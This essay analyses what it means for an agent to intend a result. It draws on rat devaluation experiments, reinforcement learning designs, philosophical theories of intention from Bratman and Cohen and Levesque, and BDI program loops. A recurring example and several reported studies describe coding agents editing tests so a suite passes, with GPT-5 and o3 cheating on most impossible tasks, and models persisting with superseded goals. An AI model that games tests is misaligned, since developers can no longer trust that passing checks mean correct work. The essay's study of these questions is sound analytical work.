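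A better reply is that the thermostat adapts to very few interventions. If somebody cuts the wire to the boiler, it doesn't switch to another heat source, and if somebody holds a match to its sensor, it leaves the boiler off while the room goes cold. It is far from robustly optimal, so the theorem that connects behaviour with subjective intent hardly applies to it. This reply makes intent a matter of degree, and nobody has said how much adaptation is enough.

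### When every alternative gives the same result

Suppose the coding agent must either edit the test or repair the code. Either change is certain to make the suite pass, and the agent edits the test because that takes less effort. Since the suite passes whatever the agent does, on Ward and colleagues' definition the agent cannot intend the suite to pass and intends only to save effort. But a person who chose the easier of two ways to get a suite passing would surely intend it to pass.

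The legal philosopher R. A. Duff proposed a different test, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to software. An agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. The edit would have failed if the suite still failed afterward, so the agent intended the pass. The edit would not have failed if someone had noticed the bug, so the agent did not intend the bug to go unnoticed, unless it was a saboteur or needed approval. Duff's test gives better answers here, but it is harder to apply to a program, because deciding what the program would consider a failure is close to deciding what it intended. Alternatively, we can keep the guarantee test and include doing nothing in the comparison, even if the agent was not free to do nothing. The pass then counts as intended again.

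An agent may also prefer an action for its own sake. Suppose training rewarded the agent for editing, whatever the result, so that editing is worth an extra 2 and its total value rises from 9 to 11. With a pass guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, so the agent still edits the test. If we could guarantee the extra 2 as well, doing nothing would be worth 12, and both the pass and the extra value from editing would count as intended. But if only editing can provide that extra value, we can't guarantee it to an agent that does nothing. An investigator who saw the agent edit the test with or without a guaranteed pass might conclude that the pass played no part in its choice. To check, the investigator could offer the agent two equally easy edits, only one of which would make the suite pass.

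## How the expected result comes to select the action

The coding agent might edit the failing test because it expects the edit to make the suite pass, or because training rewarded similar edits. In the second case the suite passes just as reliably, but that result plays no part in the choice. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or only repeating an action that was rewarded in that cage before. Psychologists distinguish the two by making the food worthless and seeing whether the rat still presses. This test resembles guaranteeing the result, but it removes the result's value instead of the need to act for it.

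### Spoiling the food

The usual criterion for goal-directed action comes from *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) and related papers. An action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because it knows that the action causes a certain result and because it values that result now. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded there before, whether or not the animal still values the result.

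An early experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams tested whether a reward's present value affects behavior. *Investigating habits* reports that animals first learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which made the animals feel sick, and returned them to the task with no reward available. Animals with only moderate training now pressed less.

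Experimenters change the reward's value while the animal is away from the lever, and then withhold the reward during the test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that these steps keep the animal from learning anything new about pressing. To press less, the animal has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings food and that the food is now bad.

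A sick rat might also press less because it does less of everything. Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this by training animals on two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. In the version that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the animal then eats as much as it wants of one reward, say the pellets. If it then presses less but pulls the chain as often as before, general sluggishness can't explain the change.

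To test whether an animal knows what its action causes, experimenters use contingency degradation. They start giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less, although it still likes the food.

Adams also found that long training can remove the effect of devaluation. Overtrained rats pressed about as much whether or not the food had lost its value, in some experiments even after tasting the devalued food. The standard explanation is that a link from the situation to the action gradually takes over from the link between the action and its result. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, overtrained rats and humans also seem insensitive to contingency degradation.

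The evidence that practice turns actions into habits is weaker than this suggests. *Expected Value of Control* points to many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two foods. The effect is hard to produce in people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to do so. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* adds three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. People who had overtrained for three days cut back on pressing as much as those with less practice. An action is therefore not necessarily a habit just because an agent has performed it thousands of times.

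An animal can also fail the devaluation test without having a habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Apparently they had to learn from experience that the pellets were worth less in that state. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Before concluding anything from continued pressing, an experimenter should check whether the animal still eats the food when offered it.

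### Stored values and predicted results

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A *model-free* agent picks the action with the highest stored value, while a *model-based* agent calculates each action's value when it has to choose, based on what the action leads to and how good that result is.

The standard example of model-free learning is Q-learning, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes in a discussion of which programs are agents. After each action, the program adjusts the stored value *Q* of what it just did:

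$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *R* the immediate reward, and *Q(s′,a′)* the stored value of the best action in the next situation. The learning rate *α* sets how far each update moves the stored value, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The part in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the stored one.

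Suppose a program can press a lever or rest. Pressing brings food, which the program then eats. Eating gives a reward of 10 and resting gives a reward of 1. Let *α* be one half and *γ* be 1, so there is no discounting. The values of pressing and eating start at 0.

| Trial | Stored value of pressing | Stored value of eating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | Almost 10 | Almost 10 |

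On the first trial, pressing gains no value, because it brings no reward by itself and eating has no stored value yet. On the second trial, pressing leads to a situation where eating has a value of 5, so the value of pressing moves halfway to 5. Pressing thus gets credit for the food, but the program stores only the number, with no record that it came from food.

From the same trials, a model-based agent learns that pressing leads to food and that food is worth 10. Butlin's example is the R-Max algorithm, which keeps one table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and begins the sequence of actions with the most reward.

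Now move both agents to another room and let them eat the food there until they have learned that it is worth nothing.

| | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Pressing is worth 10, resting 1 | Pressing leads to food, food is worth 10, resting is worth 1 |
| After devaluation | Eating falls to 0, pressing stays at 10 | Food falls to 0, pressing still leads to food |
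| Back at the lever | Compares 10 with 1 and presses | Compares 0 with 1 and rests |

Both agents have learned equally well that the food is worthless. But the first agent's rule changes the value of pressing only after a press, and the agent could not press in the other room.

If no food arrives, each press halves the agent's stored value for pressing, from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, so the agent presses four times and then rests. It would have done the same if the food had kept its value, because it gets no food in the test either way. To detect a habit, experimenters therefore need to compare agents whose food lost its value with agents whose food did not. They withhold the food because, if it arrived after every press, the stored value would fall for an agent whose food had become worthless but stay at 10 for an agent that still liked the food, and experimenters could mistake that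 difference for goal-directed action.

Contingency degradation separates the two designs less clearly. If food also arrives after resting, a model-free agent at the lever will gradually store a higher value for resting and press less, without representing what causes the food. People in the key-press experiments adapted to the new contingency, but a model-free learner could have done so too.

### Designs in between

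Many programs combine the two kinds of value. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline a hybrid design due to Daw and colleagues, which weights them:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{MB}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

The agent is purely model-free at *w* = 0 and purely model-based at *w* = 1. In the lever example, pressing is worth 10(1 − *w*) after devaluation and resting is worth 1, so the agent stops pressing only if *w* is above 0.9. An agent with *w* = 0.8 predicts that pressing will bring worthless food and gives this prediction most of the weight, but still presses. An experimenter who saw only this choice would conclude that the agent acts from habit. If the agent's choices are partly random and depend on the difference between the two values, the *rate* of pressing is more informative.

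Another design uses a model to update stored values between visits to the lever. The program simulates pressing, predicts worthless food, and updates the stored value of pressing as if it had really pressed. After four simulated presses that value is 0.625, and the agent rests as soon as it gets back to the lever. It uses only stored values to choose at that moment, but the value of pressing reflects its earlier predictions of the result. Whether the expected result selected the action depends on whether we count the earlier updates as part of the selection.

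A third kind of agent stores how much food each action eventually leads to, without the steps in between, and multiplies this by the current value of food. It passes the devaluation test immediately. But if it learns, away from the lever, that the food tray no longer opens, it will still predict that pressing the lever leads to food until it has pressed again and updated its record. It therefore meets the half of the psychologists' criterion about the result's value better than the half about how the action leads to the result.

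The best design may vary with the circumstances. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* treats habits as fast and planning as accurate. It simulates a lever task in which the food's value drops from 1 to −1. On this approach, an agent that acts from habit saves time and could have predicted the result if it had taken longer.

### Dretske and Butlin on what learning adds

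The model-free agent does not represent food as the result of pressing, but we can still explain its pressing by the food it used to get. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn about the agent from such an explanation.

Fred Dretske, in work from the 1980s and 1990s, wanted to show how the content of a thought can explain behaviour. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state leads to tasty food, so learning connects the state to pecking. The state acquires the function of causing pecking *because* it indicates red pellets, and Dretske holds that this is how it comes to represent them. We can then say that the bird pecks because it believes there are red pellets in front of it.

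This belief is about what is there now. The food's taste helped establish the connection, but on this account the bird need not expect that taste. If the pellets became worthless while the bird was elsewhere, it could go on pecking and still satisfy Dretske's conditions. Those conditions require behaviour to depend on a thought, but the thought need not be about the result.

Dretske insisted that the connection between the expected result and the action come from learning. Daniel Dennett asked why it could not come from evolution or design instead. Without the learning requirement, a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this result unattractive and suggests that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into building it, though he accepts that a full defence would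 need more.

Butlin's main complaint is that Dretske's theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to produce the label "panda" when an internal pattern correlated with pandas occurred. It meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that the program must learn to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. AlexNet could not learn in this way, because its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. A program that learns Atari games by Q-learning can, because a move that scores no points may lead to a position from which it can score many.

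Both lever agents qualify by this standard, because each learns to press to get a later chance to eat. A program would not qualify if it chose between two levers that each gave a reward immediately and changed nothing else. Butlin also excludes a program that plans with a model its programmer supplied, since it hasn't learned anything. That makes agency depend more on a program's history than on how it chooses.

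Butlin then explains goals, starting from functions in biology. A trait has the function of producing the effect that natural selection preserved it for, so a heart has the function of pumping blood. Not every effect that keeps a thing in existence is a function. A leaking gas hose may stay broken because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but the leak doesn't have the function of poisoning people. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback, like natural selection, produces functions. On this account, a whole system has a goal, rather than just parts with functions, when it selects outputs because outputs of that kind have contributed to reward over a series of interactions.

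This is the clearest version of the view that an agent need not represent its goal. Its advantage is that it explains why the model-free agent is making a mistake when it presses for worthless food. Training gave the agent a standard of success, namely more reward, and its pressing now falls short of that standard. A rock rolling downhill has no such standard. But the account does not predict whether an agent will keep pressing, and Butlin does not intend it to. He says explicitly that goals in his sense mark out agency in general, and he leaves aside the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour.

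I see two costs in tying goals to training, though "cost" is perhaps too strong for the first.

If a second program is trained only to copy the first one's choices, it will press in the same situations, and will keep pressing after devaluation if the first one does, even though the two have different histories. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was insensitive to instrumental value. Butlin may be right about where norms come from, but an observer trying to predict the copy would do better to ignore its history and treat it like the original.

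The other drawback is that a history of reward often fails to single out one goal. In CoinRun, for example, the agent earned its reward by reaching the coin, which was always at the end of the level during training, so the goal it learned could be to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level.

### States that direct behaviour

On a stricter view, the agent must contain something that stands for the result. The philosopher Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. Desires and intentions are directive representations. But a spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract also shapes what the body does, and it seems wrong to say that its firing represents a command. Ward calls such a state a trigger and asks what a directive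 state needs to be more than a trigger.

For an outcome to help explain a system's behaviour, the system must be able to bring it about through different behaviours. A state in the part of a monkey's brain that prepares movements may lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. In each case, mentioning the outcome explains how the system reaches it when circumstances change. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract can do so in only one way, so an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

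The state must make a specific contribution, so that small changes to it produce small changes in the outcome. For example, brain states that keep a person balanced help with throwing a ball but do not represent throwing. The state needs only the capacity to work in several ways, so one that has always produced the same grasp still counts if it would have produced a different grasp after an injury.

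Zina Ward rejects an alternative test based only on behaviour. On one reading of the philosopher Carolyn Price, a movement must be explained by a represented goal if it serves different functions on different occasions. A bacterium whips its tail both to escape danger and to find food, so the test would imply that it has represented goals, however simple its internal workings. Ward instead asks whether one internal state can lead to several behaviours.

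It is hard to say how to count behaviours. A heart can pump at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these are different behaviours, the heart has two ways of circulating blood. Zina Ward suggests that either the purposes of an explanation or the part of the system that responds to the state could settle how finely to divide behaviour. On the first suggestion, whether a state is a representation depends on who is explaining the system and why, and the second suggestion still needs to be worked out.

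The model-free agent's stored value for pressing can lead only to pressing, so it does not represent food. If the agent has several ways to push the lever, another of its states may represent a pressed lever, a result that comes before the food. In the model-based agent, the record that food is worth 10 could lead to pressing a lever, pulling a chain or opening a box, and would stop doing so if the food lost its value.

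But an animal can pursue a goal flexibly without being sensitive to the goal's value. Suppose a navigation system always steers an animal to its birthplace, by swimming or flying as needed. Zina Ward would count the system's controlling state as a representation. If the birthplace became useless for breeding, the animal might still go there by whatever route was open. It would represent its goal, but the goal's present value would play no part in selecting it, so psychologists would require more before calling the journey goal-directed.

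So we can use different views for different purposes. Training can give a program a goal, in the sense of a standard it meets or misses, even if the program doesn't represent the result. To intend a result, though, an agent has to choose the action for the sake of that result, so some state has to connect the two. If the result is a means or its value can change, the choice should change when that value does.

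### Changing what results are worth to a language model

A language-model agent partly fits both sides. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded moves more likely, much as it raises a stored value, but the agent can also write out what an edit would lead to and choose on that basis. In 2022, Butlin held that plain language models were not agents because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs, though he thought their ability to predict could be one step towards agency. Developers now train coding agents on long tasks in which each command affects the agent's later inputs, so Butlin's reason for excluding language models does not apply to these agents.

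*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a devaluation test on language models. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, presented as a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

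The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, and the judges could tell the difference, because entries written when the prompt urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without the urging. Entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause, so text about consequences can affect the work, although this may be a trained reaction to harmful topics.

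The result is good evidence that the models did not adjust their effort to outcomes they had ranked, but weaker evidence that their writing is habitual. Adams's rats had learned to press to get the food, whereas nobody had trained these models to write essays to save lives abroad. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor or thought that a better essay would make a difference. In that case, they did not meet the first half of Dickinson and Balleine's criterion, and the value of the outcome could not affect their effort.

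Other experiments replace the goal midway. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated share portfolio for profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The experimenters did not announce the change, so some models may not have registered it, much like the rats that had never eaten the pellets when less hungry.

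In another experiment, newer models took over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had been investing to cut emissions before it was supposed to switch to profit. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable shares, but kept the environmental shares they had inherited. They did worse when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. No training took place during the simulation, and a different model had made the earlier trades, so the result only resembles overtraining. The record of past actions in the agent's input seems to have had an effect of its own.

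If old goals generally persisted in this way, agents should find it harder to drop a requirement than to add one. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly with 181 web tasks in which a simulated user revises the request, for example by asking for an overnight flight instead of a daytime one. Five current models adjusted suitably straight after about 67 to 69% of revisions. On the simpler tasks, all five satisfied fewer requirements when the user replaced one than when the user only added some, but on the harder tasks all five did slightly better with replacements. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results show no consistent sign of an old goal persisting like a habit.

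An agent's knowledge of what an action causes can fail to guide its choice. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language-model agents became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Telling them not to repeat themselves did not help. The study attributes the repetition to the text of the failed call, which stays in the input and which the agents tend to copy, rather than to a misunderstanding of the error message. In this case, at least, the text of the earlier call influenced the choice more than the result the agent had reason to expect.

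An agent may also be slow to respond to a new value for reasons other than habit. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and lost their progress if they switched to another. GPT-5 stuck with its first choice longer than people did after switching had become worthwhile. When it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, which suggests it had been tracking the values all along.

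### If a passing suite no longer counts

Suppose the developer tells the coding agent that a passing suite no longer counts and only correct code does. In the earlier example, a pass was worth 10, with 1 subtracted for editing the test and 4 for repairing the code. If correct code is now worth 10 and a pass nothing, repairing is worth 6 and editing −1. A model-based agent with these values would repair the code, while a model-free agent that had stored the earlier value of 9 for editing would still edit the test.

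Zhong and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they varied the instructions for their impossible programming tasks. In the loosest version, the agent was instructed to follow the specification and pass all tests. A second version left out the instruction to pass the tests. With either one, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. In the strictest version, the agent was instructed to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain the error, and not tailor the code to pass. Cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

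Even without a request to pass the tests, the agents had reason to think that passing mattered, because they could still see which tests had failed and submit again. The strictest instruction lowered the value of a pass, but it also directly forbade the cheating and offered an alternative. GPT-5 may therefore have stopped cheating because a pass was no longer worth having, or because it was following a rule. A third of o3's cheating remained despite both the lower value of a pass and the rule.

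Language adds a problem that the rat experiments do not have, because the developer's announcement is part of the situation in which the agent acts. An agent with enough training could have stored a low value for editing tests when the prompt says that tests don't count. It would then pass the devaluation test without predicting anything. An investigator should therefore lower the value of a pass in a way that training is unlikely to have covered, such as a note in the project's build settings showing that another program discards the test suite's result. If the agent reads the note for some other purpose and later does not edit the test, a stored response becomes a less likely explanation.

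The two-action design would help too. Suppose the agent can edit one file to make the suite pass and another to clear a formatting warning. If the pass loses its value, an agent that was editing to get the pass should leave the first file alone and still edit the second. It should also stop seeking a pass in other ways, such as skipping the test or writing code that recognises it. If only the direct edit becomes rarer, the agent may have learned something about editing rather than about passing.

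Continued editing would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have a habit or might want the suite to pass for its own sake. Feeling sick changed how much the rat valued the food, but the developer's announcement changes only how much the developer values a pass. An agent that wanted approval would stop editing, because a pass would no longer bring any. An agent whose final goal was the pass would have no reason to stop, and its editing would be as goal-directed as before.

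To distinguish this agent from a habitual one, the investigator can change what editing does while keeping the value of a pass the same. Suppose the test runner restores the original test before every run, and the agent learns this from the runner's code before it has tried any edit. The agent that wants a pass should then look for another way to get one, while the habitual agent should still open the test file and change the number.

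## Keeping to an intention over time

An agent can choose every action for the sake of its expected result without settling on a course of action. A version of the coding agent that works out the best command from scratch at each step might start repairing the code, find that editing the test has become slightly quicker, open the test file, and then find that the repair is now quicker. Each choice would pass the devaluation test, but the agent never decides between the repair and the edit. In the fuller sense of intending, a decision shapes what the agent considers and does later.

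### Bratman's planning theory

In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, Bratman accepts that an agent without plans can act purposively. A cat's desires and beliefs may be enough to explain what it does. He is also unsure whether people need an intention for everything they do voluntarily. If someone throws you a ball without warning and you catch it, you control the catch, but it is so automatic that looking for an intention behind it seems strained. Unlike cats, adult humans often decide now what to do later, and then reason from that decision.

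Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it doesn't specify how he will get from his hotel to the airport, which he must now work out. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost. He still weighs options using his desires and beliefs, but only the options that his earlier plans allow. Having decided on a cab, he will normally try to take it at six o'clock, and if he misses the first one he will look for another.

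A person's plans should be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, and the person should work out the means early enough to carry the plans out. Bratman's tests for intended means, which separated the two bomber pilots, rest on the same roles. Plans also need some stability. People can revise them, but they have limited time and attention for deliberating, and a plan they kept reconsidering would be useless for coordination.

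An intention is more than a strong desire. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that someone can reasonably want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that they can't do both, but that intending both would be irrational. His objection to Davidson also applies here, since a desire can't distinguish the option someone picks from others that are equally attractive.

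An intention is also not just a belief about what one will do, since people foresee many things they don't intend. The philosopher David Velleman makes the subtler proposal that an intention is a special belief that refers to itself. Bratman replies that this makes it hard to separate intention from the foresight of side effects, and hard to explain how intentions give people reasons to act.

The demand for consistency also separates intending a result from trying to bring it about. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he knows the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Since each target is difficult, it makes sense to aim at both. If he hits target 1 through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit target 1, he must equally have intended to hit target 2, and he would have had two intentions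 he knew were incompatible. He has done nothing irrational, so he can't have intended both. Perhaps he intended only to hit one or the other. A coding agent that starts rival repairs in two copies of a project, knowing that the developer will accept only one, is in the same position. An observer who sees it working on one repair can't infer that it has settled on that repair.

Bratman's case against reducing intentions to anything else is partly indirect. He thinks that once we have described what intentions do in planning, we have little reason left to reduce them. This argument is persuasive against identifying an intention with what someone wants or believes at a particular moment, but it leaves open whether a pattern of goals and beliefs over time could play the same role in planning. The best-known formal theory of intention reduces intention to such a pattern.

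### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out to specify how an artificial agent should balance its beliefs, goals, actions and intentions, mainly by stating when the agent may drop a goal. Its logic describes possible courses of events, each a single line running from the past into the future. An agent believes whatever is true in all the courses of events it considers possible. It chooses some of these courses, and its goals are whatever is true in all the ones it chooses.

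| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (BEL *x p*) | Agent *x* believes *p* |
| (GOAL *x p*) | *p* is true in every course of events that *x* has chosen |
| (HAPPENS *x a*) | *x* does *a* next |
| (DONE *x a*) | *x* has just done *a* |
| *a*; *b* | *a* and then *b* |
| *p*? | A test that succeeds if *p* is true at that point |
| □*p* | *p* is true from now on |
| (LATER *p*) | *p* is false now but will become true |
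| (BEFORE *p q*) | If *q* comes true, *p* comes true first |

In this notation, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out while proposing repairs to the theory, a persistent goal is

$$\begin{aligned}(\text{P-GOAL}\;x\;p) \equiv\;& (\text{GOAL}\;x\;(\text{LATER}\;p)) \land (\text{BEL}\;x\;\neg p)\\ &\land [\text{BEFORE}\;((\text{BEL}\;x\;p) \lor (\text{BEL}\;x\;\Box\neg p))\;\;\neg(\text{GOAL}\;x\;(\text{LATER}\;p))]\end{aligned}$$

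The agent has the goal that *p* come true later, believes that *p* is false now, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. An intention is a persistent goal about the agent's own conduct. An intention to do an action *a* is

$$(\text{INTEND}_1\;x\;a) \equiv (\text{P-GOAL}\;x\;(\text{DONE}\;x\;(\text{BEL}\;x\;(\text{HAPPENS}\;a))?;\,a))$$

The persistent goal here is to have done *a* immediately after believing that *a* was about to happen. The belief excludes doing *a* by accident or without knowing it. An intention to bring about a state *p* is

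$$\begin{aligned}(\text{INTEND}_2\;x\;p) \equiv (\text{P-GOAL}\;x\;\exists e\,(\text{DONE}\;x\;[&(\text{BEL}\;x\;\exists e'\,(\text{HAPPENS}\;x\;e';\,p?))\\ &\land \neg(\text{GOAL}\;x\;\neg(\text{HAPPENS}\;x\;e;\,p?))]?;\;e;\;p?))\end{aligned}$$

This time the persistent goal is to have done something, *e*, that ended with *p* being true. Just before doing *e*, the agent must have believed that some sequence of its actions, *e′*, would achieve *p*, and its chosen futures must not have excluded achieving *p* through *e*.

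To intend to edit the test, the coding agent must know which action it is about to take, but to intend the suite to pass, it needs only to believe that it is about to do something that will work. The actions it ends up taking can differ from the ones it had in mind, as they usually do in a long debugging session. The final condition limits which actions can fulfil the intention. In the earlier notes file case, the accident that made the suite pass doesn't fulfil the agent's intention if the suite didn't pass in that way in any of the agent's chosen futures.

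Cohen and Levesque thus accept both sides of the dispute over whether people intend actions or results, although, like propositionalists, they turn an intended action into a statement that should become true. Their definition also makes an agent's present commitment depend partly on what it does later. Khan (2007) observes in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* that we can't know whether an agent has a persistent goal until it drops the goal. Two coding agents might be in identical states today, but if one gives up tomorrow for no reason, it had no persistent goal today. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the thesis behind the later article, adds that an agent could be wrong about its own commitments.

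Cohen and Levesque recognised that an agent would be fanatical if it kept every goal until it had succeeded or failed. They therefore allow a goal to depend on a further condition, such as a larger goal it serves or somebody else's request. The agent may drop the goal if it learns that the condition no longer holds. For example, an agent that is trying to make the test suite pass only because the developer asked can stop if it learns that the developer no longer wants this.

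### Going to the dentist without intending the pain

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and is sure that it will hurt, does not intend to be in pain. This is the standard test for a logic of intention, because such logics tend to imply that agents intend everything they expect.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient's chosen futures are all futures she considers possible. Since she believes that fillings hurt, every chosen future with a filling also contains pain. Pain therefore counts as one of her goals, but it need not be a *persistent* goal. If a friend convinces her that a new anaesthetic works, some of her chosen futures will be painless. Pain will then stop being a goal, although she doesn't believe that she has suffered it or that she never will, so it was never an intention.

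Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this definition works only if the patient changes her mind. If she always believes that fillings hurt, she never has reason to drop the pain and keep the filling, so the definition can't distinguish the two. The objection is right, because the definition depends only on what she actually goes on to do, when it should depend on whether she *would* drop the pain if she could.

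Their own logic treats intention as a basic state alongside belief and goals, in line with Bratman's claim that it can't be reduced to them. Each possible world is a tree, with branches for the different things the agent could do. For each world she believes possible, the worlds that represent her goals must include a pruned version of it, which keeps her goals achievable. But they can also include worlds that don't correspond to any she believes possible, such as one with a painless filling. Only what is true in *all* these worlds is a goal, so pain isn't one of her goals, however certain she is of it. She can still take it into account, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

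This solves the problem as they pose it, but the logic requires the patient to intend too little. Even if she believes that she can have the tooth filled only by going to a dentist, she doesn't have to intend to go, because the logic treats means and side effects alike as things she believes will accompany the filling. To tell them apart, we have to know how the filling is supposed to come about, which Bratman's tests and the causal definitions of intent take into account. Rao and Georgeff also concede that their agents intend every logical truth, so the patient intends that it will either rain or not rain.

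### Goals that come true by themselves

Singh, in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that a theory of commitment has to connect it with the rationality of limited agents, and faults Cohen and Levesque's on this score. Singh's most damaging objection concerns a theorem that was meant to be a strength of their logic. It says that under certain conditions an agent's persistent goals will come true. The proof runs roughly as follows:

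1. The agent has a persistent goal that *p*.
2. Agents don't pursue a goal forever, so at some point it will drop this one.
3. Before doing so, it must believe that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.
4. By assumption, it doesn't come to believe that *p* will never be true, so it comes to believe that *p* is true.
5. By assumption, it is right about such things, so *p* is true.

No step requires the agent to act. An agent that met these conditions and wanted an abandoned program to attract a million users would get those users without writing any code. Creel and colleagues respond by ruling out endless procrastination. They require the agent to form, at some point, a plan that it expects to achieve the goal, unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible.

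Singh also found that agents can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is not yet true, but an agent that has just run the test suite believes that it has done so. It therefore can't intend to run the suite again immediately, as programmers often do to see whether a failure was a fluke. Creel and colleagues reply that each action should have its own intended outcome. A lumberjack's second stroke is meant to cut deeper than the first, and a second test run is meant to provide a result to compare with the first. This seems right about most repeated actions, and it agrees with the view that we normally act for the sake of results.

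The remaining objection concerns agents that do several things at once. Suppose the coding agent alternates between fixing two bugs. To intend a series of steps in Cohen and Levesque's sense, it has to believe that exactly that series is about to happen, so it would need to know in advance how it will interleave the two repairs. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which adds a plan that the agent is sure will work.

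Weak intention fits Bratman's partial plans well, but strong intention requires too much confidence. A coding agent that gave its repair a 50% chance of success could begin work without strongly intending to fix the bug, and the assassin who fires from a great distance would not strongly intend to kill.

### A program loop built on intentions

Software engineers have built many systems on beliefs, desires and intentions, usually called BDI systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. Creel's thesis mentions that the Procedural Reasoning System, an early example, was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Practical Reasoning Agents*, build up a program loop for such systems, which for the coding agent would go roughly like this:

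1. The agent takes in new information and updates its beliefs. The output of the suite tells it that one test fails.
2. It generates options from its beliefs and present intentions, such as repairing the code, editing the test or asking the developer.
3. It deliberates, choosing among the options that are compatible with one another. The chosen option becomes an intention, for example to have the suite pass with correct code.
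4. It makes a plan, such as to find the function, correct the calculation and rerun the suite.
5. It executes the first step of the plan, observes the result and updates its beliefs again.
6. If it has achieved the intention, or believes that it can't, it drops the intention and returns to step 1.
7. Otherwise it decides whether to reconsider. If so, it generates options and deliberates again.
8. If the plan no longer suits its intentions and beliefs, it makes a new plan. It then returns to step 5.

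The later steps correct faults in a simpler loop, in which the agent chooses an intention, makes a plan and runs it to the end. An agent using that loop would keep typing into a file that a colleague had deleted. Checking the plan after each action solves this, but an agent that checks only its plan does not check whether its intention still makes sense.

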